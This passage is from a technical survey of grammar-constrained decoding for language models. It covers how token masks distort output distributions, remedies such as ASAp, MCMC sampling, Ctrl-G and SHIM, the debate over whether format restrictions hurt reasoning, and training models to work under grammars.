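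Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate the mismatch with a tiny grammar. Terminal B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and terminal C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. A valid text alternates the two, starting with B and ending with C, as in "abac" or "abbacc". The model's tokens are a, b, c, ab, ac and aba. Applying the grammar to them gives these masks:

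| Text so far | Allowed tokens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | a, ab, aba | The text must start with a B, and "ac" would start it with a C |
| ab | a, b, ac | "b" makes the B longer, while "a" and "ac" begin a C |
| aba | c | The new terminal has to be a C |

The token "aba" contains a whole B and the first letter of a C. A program that accepted only tokens matching a single terminal would wrongly block it.

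Real vocabularies are too large to check character by character at every step. GreatGramma, a tool by Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, precomputes a table listing the sequences of terminals that could result from each lexer state and token. During generation, it only has to compare these sequences with what the parser can accept. Earlier tools needed either more than a second per token or more than half an hour of preparation. GreatGramma prepares a grammar about 18 times faster than comparable tools and then takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. Fast preparation is most useful when the grammar changes with every request, as in grammar prompting. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni also found that some existing tools masked valid tokens, so a faulty mask can exclude valid outputs even when the grammar is perfect.

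Ordinary masks have another gap. They allow a token if any valid ending exists, even one that would exceed the token limit. A model writing JSON can therefore keep opening brackets until it reaches the limit with none of them closed. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a mask that also counts the remaining tokens. In one test on calls to software functions, with a 128-token limit, ordinary masks produced valid JSON 95.3% of the time and the new mask 100%. The new mask slowed generation by 10% and the ordinary one by 8%.

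### What a mask ignores

Suppose a model begins a text with token A (probability 0.9) or token B (0.1). Its continuation is always valid after B, but only 1% of the time after A.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of the model's valid texts | Share under a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 92% | 10% |

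If the model wrote without the mask and a program kept only the valid texts, about 92% of them would begin with B. The mask, however, allows A because a valid ending exists, so the model picks A nine times out of ten. The mask then forces the model into an ending it would almost never have written otherwise.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact formula for the next token:

p(v | y, valid) = p(v | y) × h(yv) / h(y).

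Here y is the text so far, v is a candidate token, and h(y) is the probability that the unconstrained model would finish y validly. At the start of the example, h is 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, so A should get 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or about 0.08. A mask replaces h(yv) with 1 whenever h(yv) is above zero, so it accounts for whether a valid ending exists but not how likely one is. Computing h exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible valid endings, which is infeasible for a large language model.

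The effect on a whole text follows from a derivation in *AdapTrack* (2025). At each step, some share α of the model's probability falls on allowed tokens, and rescaling divides by that share. A valid text with probability P therefore has the masked probability

P / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

For texts that begin with B, every share is 1. If the valid ending after A is a single token, its share is 0.01, and the mask raises that text's probability a hundredfold, from 0.009 to 0.9. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the accumulated change a "projection tax". The change is largest when the model puts little probability on the allowed tokens at many steps.

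Since no share can exceed 1, masking never makes a valid text less likely. In the example, the valid texts that begin with B keep their 10%, and the mask only replaces invalid texts that begin with A with valid ones. This fits the argument in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that, for a fixed chain of reasoning, masking the final answer generally improves it. Masking can therefore produce better results than unconstrained writing and still do worse than choosing among the model's own valid texts.

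The distortion also appears with real models. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000. The mask also allows a 0 as the fifth digit because the string may end there, although a model trying to end on a 1 would hardly ever stop after a 0.

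### Remedies that draw more samples

Rejection sampling needs no mask. It lets the model write freely and retries until a text passes the test. The accepted texts have exactly the right proportions, but nothing limits the number of attempts. The A and B example needs about nine on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write test scripts for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 fitted the grammar, or about 250 attempts for each valid script.

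Park, Wang and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling valid texts in the model's own proportions. Their algorithm, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), keeps the mask and estimates h from earlier samples. It starts with h set to 1 for every text that can still become valid, so the first sample is an ordinary masked one. In the example, that sample will probably begin with A. As the rest of the text is generated, the mask removes 99% of the model's probability, so ASAp lowers its estimate of h(A) to 0.01. On the next draw, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 1 for B, which gives B its correct probability of 92%.

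Every text from ASAp is valid. Its estimates of h are never too low, and they approach the true values as the samples accumulate. This takes many samples, because a real text has a huge number of branches and the program gets information about a branch only by visiting it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability and slows down when there are many different errors to find.

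Park, Wang and colleagues used Mistral 7B to draw 2,000 samples with each method for 36 problems, most of which asked for short programs. ASAp's samples were closer to the target overall on both kinds of programming problem, but not on the few parsing problems. Restoring the model's own probabilities helps only if they favour good answers, and the effect on correct answers varied widely. On one problem, ASAp gave the correct program 1,588 times and plain masking 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and plain masking 363 times. ASAp was still far from its target there after 2,000 samples, and the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely answer. The two methods solved nearly the same set of problems.

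Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a general method for reaching a target distribution through small random changes. Their program starts with a masked text w, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending under the mask, which gives a candidate w′. It accepts the candidate with probability

min(1, [P(w′) × q(w | w′)] / [P(w) × q(w′ | w)]),

where P is the model's own probability for a text and q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w. If the program rejects the candidate, it keeps the old text. After a set number of steps, it returns the current one.

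In the simplest version, the program rewrites the whole text each time. Suppose there is one valid text beginning with A and one beginning with B. Moving from A to B gives a ratio of (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.009 × 0.1) = 100, so the program always accepts that move. The reverse move has a ratio of 1/100, so the program accepts it about once in every hundred proposals. The share of A falls from 90% to about 34% after ten steps and 16% after twenty, and eventually approaches 8%.

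The chain can stop at any time with a valid text, and more steps never move its distribution further from the target. This guarantee requires only that the program sometimes rewrite the text from the beginning. Rejection sampling is as good in this small example, since ten attempts produce a valid text 68% of the time and in exactly the right proportions. The chain is more useful when unmasked texts are almost never valid, as with the SQLite scripts. On those scripts, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than plain masked samples. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used their own samples as starting inputs for fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. The resulting tests reached more of the software's code than those that started from masked or ASAp samples. Fuzzing needs varied inputs, so a mask that keeps producing the same few texts is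 a handicap.

*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduces a method that starts from an unmasked draft and looks for valid texts near it. For each position in the draft, the program computes how likely every alternative token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. It then treats the positions as independent, a crude approximation that lets it calculate exactly how probable each combination of tokens is once the rule holds. The program draws several valid texts from this approximation, gives more weight to those to which the full model assigns a higher probability than the approximation does, and picks one according to the weights. In the paper's example, the draft "He's full of" followed by a banned swear word becomes "He's full time employed".

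Every text obeys the rule, but the proportions are only approximately right. The model also has to score many one-token variants of each draft, and the method depends on a good valid text being close to the draft. A model using this method solved every Sudoku puzzle in a test, while two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 45% and 26%. This result is weak evidence that the method preserves the model's choices, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution, which any method that enforces all the rules must find. In a more relevant test, banning a list of toxic expressions this way reduced toxic output more than earlier methods did.

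Diffusion language models predict many positions at once, and their predictions for those positions are already independent of one another. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that a program can sample exactly from those predictions under a rule written as an automaton.

### GeLaTo and Ctrl-G: learning to look ahead

A program can also train a small model once to estimate h and then use it for every text. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with a system called GeLaTo. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presented its successor, Ctrl-G. Both systems use a hidden Markov model, which treats a text as the output of a machine that moves between numbered states. The current state sets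 the probability of each token and of each possible next state. Such a model generates poor text, but everything it generates next depends only on its current state, so a program can add up the probabilities of all possible endings without listing them.

To prepare Ctrl-G, the researchers sample text from the language model, without any rule, and train the hidden Markov model to assign that text a high probability. The user then supplies a rule α as a deterministic finite automaton. For the rule that a text must contain "gets cold", the automaton has three states: the phrase hasn't started, the last word was "gets", or the phrase has appeared. During generation, Ctrl-G chooses each token x_t with probability

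p(x_t | x_<t, α) ∝ p_LM(x_t | x_<t) × p_HMM(α | x_t, x_<t).

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The first factor is the language model's ordinary next-token probability. The second is the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather is", and the finished text must contain "winter". For the next token, the model gives "perfect" a probability of 0.6 and "cold" 0.4. Two more tokens will follow. The hidden Markov model has two states. State 1 produces "winter" with probability 0.2 and is followed by each state with probability 0.5. State 2 never produces "winter" and is followed by state 1 with probability 0.1. The token after "cold" comes from state 1, and the token after "perfect" comes from state 2.

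The program works backwards from the end. With one token left, the chance of "winter" is 0.2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. With two tokens left, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.28 in state 1 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 in state 2. Multiplying by the language model's probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112 for "cold" and 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for "perfect". After rescaling, "cold" has a probability of about 90%. A mask would leave it at 40%, because "winter" could still follow either word.

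The real hidden Markov model has 32,768 states and about two billion parameters. The program fills in the same kind of table for every combination of position, hidden state and automaton state. For a text of n tokens, an automaton with m links and a hidden Markov model with h states, the work grows in proportion to n × m × h².

Ctrl-G uses a learned hidden Markov model to look ahead, and the rule is supplied separately as an automaton. The hidden Markov model contains no information about any particular rule, so it doesn't need retraining when the rule changes. Earlier systems such as FUDGE and NADO trained a neural classifier to predict whether a rule would be satisfied, and they needed new training for each new kind of rule. A person can write the automaton, or it can be learned from a corpus by any of the methods above that produce a suitable rule. Keeping the rule separate also means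 that a poor hidden Markov model can lead to awkward sentences but can't make Ctrl-G break the rule. Any token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy gets an estimate of zero, so Ctrl-G never chooses it.

GeLaTo could handle only rules about keywords. One such rule requires the text to contain "like working" and either "like eating" or "soccer". If the text so far ends in "like" and the next word is "eating", the program marks the second requirement as met and continues with the first. Ctrl-G accepts any rule written as a deterministic finite automaton. *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) lists rules that require or forbid certain words, set an exact number of words or sentences, restrict the vocabulary, or require a particular ending. A program can combine such rules automatically, although the combined automaton may be very large.

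The benefit is clearest when a sentence must end with a given phrase. When the phrase was "in the park", a masking tool called guidance wrote a fragment ending "an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### Text editing and the 2024 comparison with GPT-4

Zhang, Kung and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on 800 story passages, using TULU2, a language model with seven billion parameters. The system had to continue a passage or fill a gap in the middle, sometimes with one to three required phrases, a required length of up to 32 words, or both. For a gap, the language model received only the text before it, and the text after it became part of the rule. Human raters who didn't know the rules scored each text from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over the settings, and "acceptable" means that a text satisfied the rule and scored above 3.

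| System | Continuing: quality | Rule satisfied | Acceptable | Filling a gap: quality | Rule satisfied | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2, prompt only | 3.83 | 23% | 21% | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 43% | 2.27 | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-4 did, so the gap between GPT-4 and Ctrl-G is no guide to what a user would see today. The comparison also favored Ctrl-G in one respect. The experiment kept the most probable of 128 drafts from each system for each passage, without checking the other systems' drafts against the rule. A short program could have done this by counting words and looking for phrases, and GPT-4 would probably have had a valid draft among its 128 in most cases. The comparison with TULU2 alone remains more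 useful because it shows how much the method added to the same underlying model. The quality of the continuations went up slightly, while the share that satisfied the rule rose from 23% to 100%.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers picked 293 school mathematics problems on which TULU2 had failed to use all the numbers in the question. Requiring the solution to mention every number raised accuracy from 24.9% to 28.3%, or about ten more problems solved. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) later used Ctrl-G during reinforcement learning to steer a model towards chosen patterns of reasoning.

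### More general and cheaper lookahead

A deterministic automaton is in exactly one state at a time, so it can need an enormous number of states. Dang and colleagues extended the method to nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at once and are often much smaller. For the SQL grammar in their tests, the nondeterministic automaton had about 8,000 states and the deterministic one about 57,000 when reading characters. When reading model tokens, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, and the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one.

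They also combined the lookahead with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several drafts in parallel. After each token, the program weights the drafts to correct for the bias in how it chose the token, then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low weights. With enough drafts, the results approach the model's own proportions. The table shows the percentage of 500 database questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in SQL.

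| Method | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Mask that counts remaining tokens | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| With a hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement came from generating more drafts. The hidden Markov model made the results worse with a single draft, and with eight it was no better than a mask that only counted tokens. It also made generating function calls take three to ten times as long as without constraints, depending on the number of hidden states. Training took roughly two to five hours on one graphics processor, including sampling two million texts.

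*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller estimator called SHIM. The program samples 1,000 texts from the language model without masking and labels each valid or invalid. It then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the candidate token and the current states of the lexer and parser, which the masking tool already tracks. During generation, it adds the logarithm of the predicted probability that the text will be valid to the logit of each allowed token. The mask still blocks all other tokens, so every output remains valid. Unlike Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model, the classifier is specific to one grammar and needs retraining when the grammar changes. Retraining takes at most five minutes once the samples exist.

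They measured distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the mask in the A and B example, it would be 1.84. The table shows their average results for Mistral 7B over 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers.

| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
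| SHIM, with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM removed most of the distortion and was slightly faster than masking, perhaps because the model produced long forced endings less often. ASAp was the slowest, even with far fewer samples than it needs. On four database queries, SHIM's results were mixed, and the ordinary mask was best on the only query that joined two tables. SHIM also depends on the model producing enough valid texts to learn from. At the success rate of the SQLite scripts, 1,000 samples would contain about four valid ones.

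### NeuroLogic and DECIDER: listed words or related words

Hard rules often require particular words, as in the CommonGen test, where a model has to write a natural sentence using three to five given words. NeuroLogic (2021) treats this as a search. It keeps several partial sentences and ranks those with more of the required words higher. The search takes much more computation for long texts, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. A later version with lookahead, NeuroLogic A*esque, used all the required words in 98.8% of its sentences and scored 28.2 BLEU. GeLaTo and Ctrl-G used them all in 100% of theirs and scored 29.0 and 31.5, even though their language model, unlike A*esque's, was not trained on keywords.

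Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *DECIDER*, object that methods like NeuroLogic grab the required words as soon as possible, which leads to phrases such as "wheeled bike" that nobody would normally write. DECIDER instead favours every word that satisfies a logical rule. For CommonGen, the rule is

R(x) :- ∃c ∈ C, ¬Y(c) ∧ Rel(x, c).

In words, x satisfies the rule if the list C contains a word c that is related to x and that the sentence hasn't used yet. Two words are related if they share a stem or if ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, links them. If "classroom" is on the list, "learning" also satisfies the rule, because ConceptNet records that a classroom is used for learning. At each step, DECIDER evaluates the rule for the whole vocabulary at once and shifts the model's probabilities towards the words that satisfy it. It can shift the model's attention to earlier words in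 the same way.

A word such as "learning" makes a later mention of a classroom more natural, so ConceptNet's associations partly serve the same purpose as Ctrl-G's lookahead. But Ctrl-G estimates what this particular language model is likely to write, whereas ConceptNet records general facts about words. DECIDER's rule is also soft, so the sentence may end without "classroom".

The softer approach suits tasks with no fixed list of words to include. In a conversation test called PersonaChat, the model plays a person with a short description, such as "I have pets". A system that tries to include the description's words tends to turn every conversation back to pets. DECIDER's rule for this task favours words from the description and words that ConceptNet links to both the description and the other speaker's message. The model might then answer a question about what it is doing by saying that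 it has just been walking the dog. A person wrote this rule too, and only ConceptNet's associations come from data.

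## What rules cost in flexibility

A flawed rule can cause problems even when the decoder enforcing it causes no distortion. A learned rule may forbid a correct output because the corpus contained nothing like it. It may also leave the model no room to work out its answer, or go out of date when the language changes.

### Correct outputs that the corpus never contained

In *BenchCLAMP*, Roy, Thomson and colleagues (2022) tested masks on collections of requests paired with the formal commands that carry them out. They derived the grammars for SMCalFlow and TreeDST, which contain requests to a digital assistant, from the training examples. Whenever an expression of one type contained parts of certain other types, they added a rule allowing that combination. They did much the same for a third collection, MTOP, but for SQL they used an existing public grammar.

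They fine-tuned several models on 500 examples, 5,000 examples or the whole training set. Masking raised scores by an average of 2.7 percentage points with 500 examples and by less than 1 point with the whole set. The table shows the percentage of correct commands from T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, first without the mask and then with it. The coverage figures are for the correct test commands.

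| Collection | Coverage | 500 examples | 5,000 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMCalFlow | 99.6% | 43.5 → 48.7 | 73.8 → 75.9 | 82.6 → 83.0 |
| TreeDST | 96.3% | 58.5 → 64.1 | 85.9 → 87.2 | 90.7 → 90.3 |
| MTOP | 96.6% | 60.9 → 64.1 | 83.2 → 83.4 | 86.3 → 85.6 |

The grammar helps a well-trained model less than a poorly trained one because there are fewer mistakes to prevent. With well-trained models, the mask did slightly more harm than good on the two collections with lower coverage. Roy and colleagues attribute this to combinations missing from the training data and to a rule that the model must copy quoted phrases exactly from the request, which some of the correct answers don't do. But low coverage doesn't explain every loss. On CoSQL, a set of conversations about databases, masking lowered BART-large's scores by between 1.1 and 1.8 points, although the grammar covered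 99.4% of the correct queries. Distortion may have caused that loss.

The average gain of 2.7 points is also somewhat inflated, because the grammar came from the full training set even when the model had only 500 examples. When Roy and colleagues derived the grammar from the same 500 examples, the gains for another model, T5-large, were smaller but still substantial: 3.0 points instead of 3.7 on SMCalFlow, and 2.7 instead of 4.6 on TreeDST.

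A longer text is more likely to contain a construction that the rules lack. If a rule set includes 99% of the constructions people use, and a text contains 20 of them chosen independently, the rules accept the whole text with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. A mask also hides the failure. A check on finished text would reject the unfamiliar construction, and an operator could find it in the log. With a mask, the model never writes that construction, so the log contains only a valid command that may do the wrong thing.

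### Room to reason

A grammar that allows every correct answer can still lower accuracy if it allows nothing else, because language models solve many problems better when they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that some grammars reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

One example is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from point s to point t in a network of one-way links. If the grammar allows only 0 or 1, the model has to answer with its first token, which it computes by passing the input through a fixed number of layers. Earlier theoretical work showed that one such pass can do no more than a circuit in the class TC⁰, whose depth stays constant however long the input is. The path problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with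 very little memory. Unless TC⁰ and NL are equal, which most theorists doubt, no such model can answer correctly for every network in one token.

If the model may write intermediate steps, each token can build on the earlier ones. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a language model that imitates t steps of it by writing t tokens. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the answer grammar G to

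Gₐ → R G,

where R is the reasoning and G the final answer. They show that a suitable R always restores the lost power, while the answer itself still obeys the original grammar.

The proof assumes that the model picks its tokens deterministically, that the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and that the set of possible outputs is finite. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a JSON format with a free-text field, which allows infinitely many outputs. The positive half of the result shows only that some model could use the extra room, and a trained model may not.

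CRANE lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, such as a pair of angle brackets, then applies the mask until the closing marker. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems that use variables instead of numbers, so the answer is a formula. One problem asks what a customer pays to hire a vehicle when some hours are free, the first paid hour has one price and each later hour costs a multiple of it. With a mask from the first token, the model wrote a valid but wrong formula. With no mask, it wrote a formula with a syntax error. With CRANE, it wrote the correct formula. The table gives averages over nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

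| Method | Correct | Valid syntax | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no mask | 27.0% | 86.0% | 38 |
| Mask from the first token | 28.3% | 96.2% | 26 |
| Reasoning, no mask | 31.6% | 88.9% | 185 |
| CRANE | 36.7% | 93.7% | 196 |

The first two rows suggest that accuracy fell because the models went without reasoning, not because of the mask itself. All nine models did best with CRANE, but the scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test of only about 100 problems, so the result for any one model is rough. CRANE needs over seven times as many tokens as the full mask. It also gives up part of the guarantee, because the mask never starts if the model doesn't write the opening marker.

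In a second test, three models translated 203 reasoning problems into formal logic. The ordinary grammar for this task already allowed comments, so the models could reason in them even when the mask covered the whole output. Full masking gave 35.0% correct on average, which was better than free reasoning without a mask (29.2%) but worse than CRANE (39.9%).

### The dispute over format restrictions

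Banerjee and colleagues were responding to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported experiments in which models reasoned worse when asked for formats such as JSON, and generally worse still under stricter restrictions.

Some of Tam and colleagues' own results point to a simpler cause. When asked to join the last letters of several words in JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on school mathematics fell from 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON to 23.4% when it also specified the fields. But a parser couldn't read about 60% of its JSON on that task, so most of the drop probably came from broken syntax, which a mask would have prevented. The differences were much smaller with GPT-4o mini and a properly enforced schema, which scored 91.7% on school mathematics against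 94.6% for free text, and 86.1% against 83.1% on last letters. On classification, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), written for .txt, a company that sells structured generation, that the prompts weren't comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. With new prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 78% with structure and 77% without on school mathematics, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on tracking shuffled objects. These leads are small, and .txt has an interest in the result. The four-point lead on 150 last-letter questions is only six answers. Scoring made a bigger difference than most of the effects in dispute. On one set of recorded free-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern for locating the answer and 61% with a more forgiving one. In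 the last-letter tests, Kurt let the model reason for up to 250 characters before answering, so those results fit CRANE's argument well.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used matched prompts and found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the 24 showed an effect, one harmful and one helpful, and chance alone would produce about one. Any effect of format on these tasks was probably small, though the results don't rule one out.

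*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it, using four formats and three reasoning tests. Six open-weight models answered 61.5% of questions correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. The request therefore lowered accuracy by about four points and the mask by less than two, while the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely first and reformatted its answer in a second call. Two newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better on average with a JSON mask than in free text.

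Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss depends on how much spare capacity a model has. Fan asked models for mathematics solutions in a long JSON format, without a mask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7%, almost the same as its 89.3% in free text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Most of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens, and with four times the limit it reached 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never ran out of tokens but still fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. On harder competition problems, even Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%, though the difference is only seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance.

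The evidence that Sonnet is immune is weaker than it looks. When Fan later repeated one of Sonnet's JSON conditions, the model scored 60% and then 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's service. If that is right, a hosted model's accuracy can fall sharply even when the user changes nothing.

These tests concern layout, so they provide little evidence about rules learned from a corpus, which may ban certain words or sentence patterns and so restrict content too. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that masks often helped base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Instruction-tuned models often got worse at generation tasks but not at classification. Schall and de Melo attribute this to the mask pushing the model away from the wording it would otherwise produce and into less probable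 structures. A learned rule about wording could do the same.

Writing quality, which an accuracy score does not measure, also suffers. When Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, an AI judge's quality score for Qwen3 8B fell from 51.5 to 37.8. Removing the markup before judging recovered only part of the loss. Reformatting in a second call recovered more than half. Hidden reasoning before the answer, which had helped with mathematics, did not close the gap.

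Output can also become less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for one answer where many are equally good, such as the name of a tree. Requesting the answer in a data format lowered its average surprisal, a measure of how unusual it is, from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. This means the typical answer's probability rose from about 29% to 33%. Only six of the 44 models individually showed a clear change, all towards the most common answer, and the most original model lost 1.31 bits. This loss of variety hardly matters for a database query, but it might for a product description.

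### Keeping the rules up to date

An old grammar for a query language rejects commands added since it was written and still accepts commands that have been removed. A style guide becomes outdated in the same way. If the café decides that "cheap" is acceptable after all, rules learned from its old listings will still ban the word.

Rules learned from the model's own logs, like Autogrammar's, are also hard to update. Once a mask is in place, the model can't write anything outside the grammar, so the new logs contain no examples from which to learn missing rules. An operator could get around this by leaving a small share of requests unmasked, or by recording how much probability the mask removes at each step. A sudden rise in that amount would suggest that the model would otherwise write something the rules don't cover.

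A change of model can also break rules that used to work. Lee and colleagues applied the same XML grammar and prompt to two OpenAI models on competition mathematics. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, but its successor, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 29.5%. The newer model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Every output could pass a syntax check, so only checking the content would reveal the problem. When asked for XML without the mask, the newer model lost less than three points on average, and with a JSON mask it lost nothing. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

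It is unclear how many working hours it takes to keep the rules up to date. Autogrammar's running times cover only the computer's work, and a person still has to decide whether a new form in the corpus is a legitimate change or a common mistake. The evaluations of Autogrammar, RuleChef and the WebNLG programs didn't cover months of use, so they don't show how often someone has to make that decision.

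### Loosening the rules

The simplest way to keep flexibility is to constrain less of the text. CRANE does this with markers, and *Thinking Before Constraining* leaves the model unconstrained until certain trigger tokens appear. In a restaurant listing, a system could constrain the price and opening hours but not the description. This works when the part that must be right is easy to separate from the rest, but it can't enforce a rule that applies to the whole text, such as a ban on a word.

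Another response is to keep several versions of a rule and fall back to a looser one, as GPROJ does for names. This could also help with gaps in a learned grammar. If the model gives very little probability to every token the strict version allows, the program could switch to a looser version and flag the output for review. The flagged texts would carry a weaker guarantee, but an operator would know which ones they were.

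Soft weights, such as those in Local RetoMaton, don't ban any output outright, so a gap in the corpus does less damage. But a rule weak enough to be harmless when it is wrong may also be too weak to prevent real errors. Soft weights suit house style, where an occasional exception is fine, much better than they suit a rule that requires a closing bracket.

### Training the model to work under the grammar

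Another option is to leave the rule unchanged and train the model to adapt to it. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, September 2026) illustrates why this is needed with an example in which the grammar forbids the model's preferred words, "great" and "huge". Among the remaining words, the model slightly prefers "real", but the best valid continuation after "real" is "disaster", so the output is valid but wrong. After training, the model writes "major success" instead.

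The training uses inputs without correct answers. For each input, the model writes three random candidates under the mask. A beam search, which develops several partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate y for input x without the mask. The direct reward D is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens given the input. The reverse reward V is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the candidate, so it is higher when the candidate preserves more information. The total is

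r(x, y) = ½ D/σ_D + ½ V/σ_V,

where the two σ values put the rewards on a similar scale. The program compares each candidate's reward with the average of the other three. It makes the better candidates more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Tuccio and colleagues tested three Llama models on translating English into written labels for American Sign Language signs, sorting research abstracts by field, and finding names in text. They scored translation with BLEU and the other two tasks with F1, both out of 100. Beam search takes roughly three times as much computation as greedy decoding.

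| Task and model size | Original model, greedy | Original model, beam search | After training, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign labels, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Sign labels, 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Sign labels, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
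| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training improved greedy decoding in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average, but for names, plain beam search on the untrained model was still better. The gains were consistent only when training used both rewards. With the reverse reward alone, the largest model's score for names fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the grammar, because training on the same inputs could also make the model better at the task itself. A comparison with a model trained the same way without a mask would have helped. Each model also had only one training run per task and reward setting. GrammarRL requires new training for each new grammar, whereas Ctrl-G needs only a new automaton. GrammarRL therefore suits rules that rarely change and that the model applies very often.

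### Whether stronger models still need learned rules

The case against enforcing rules is that models increasingly follow them unaided. In BenchCLAMP (2022), masks became less useful as models saw more examples. Listing the columns in the prompt did nearly as well as slots in Zhang and colleagues' SQL test, and a prompt beat n-gram steering on the style of *Don Quixote*, although that comparison has other problems. If a strong model can follow a style guide, learning a grammar from old documents looks like a lot of work for a slightly worse result, particularly when the grammar has gaps and the model could have handled the exceptions sensibly.

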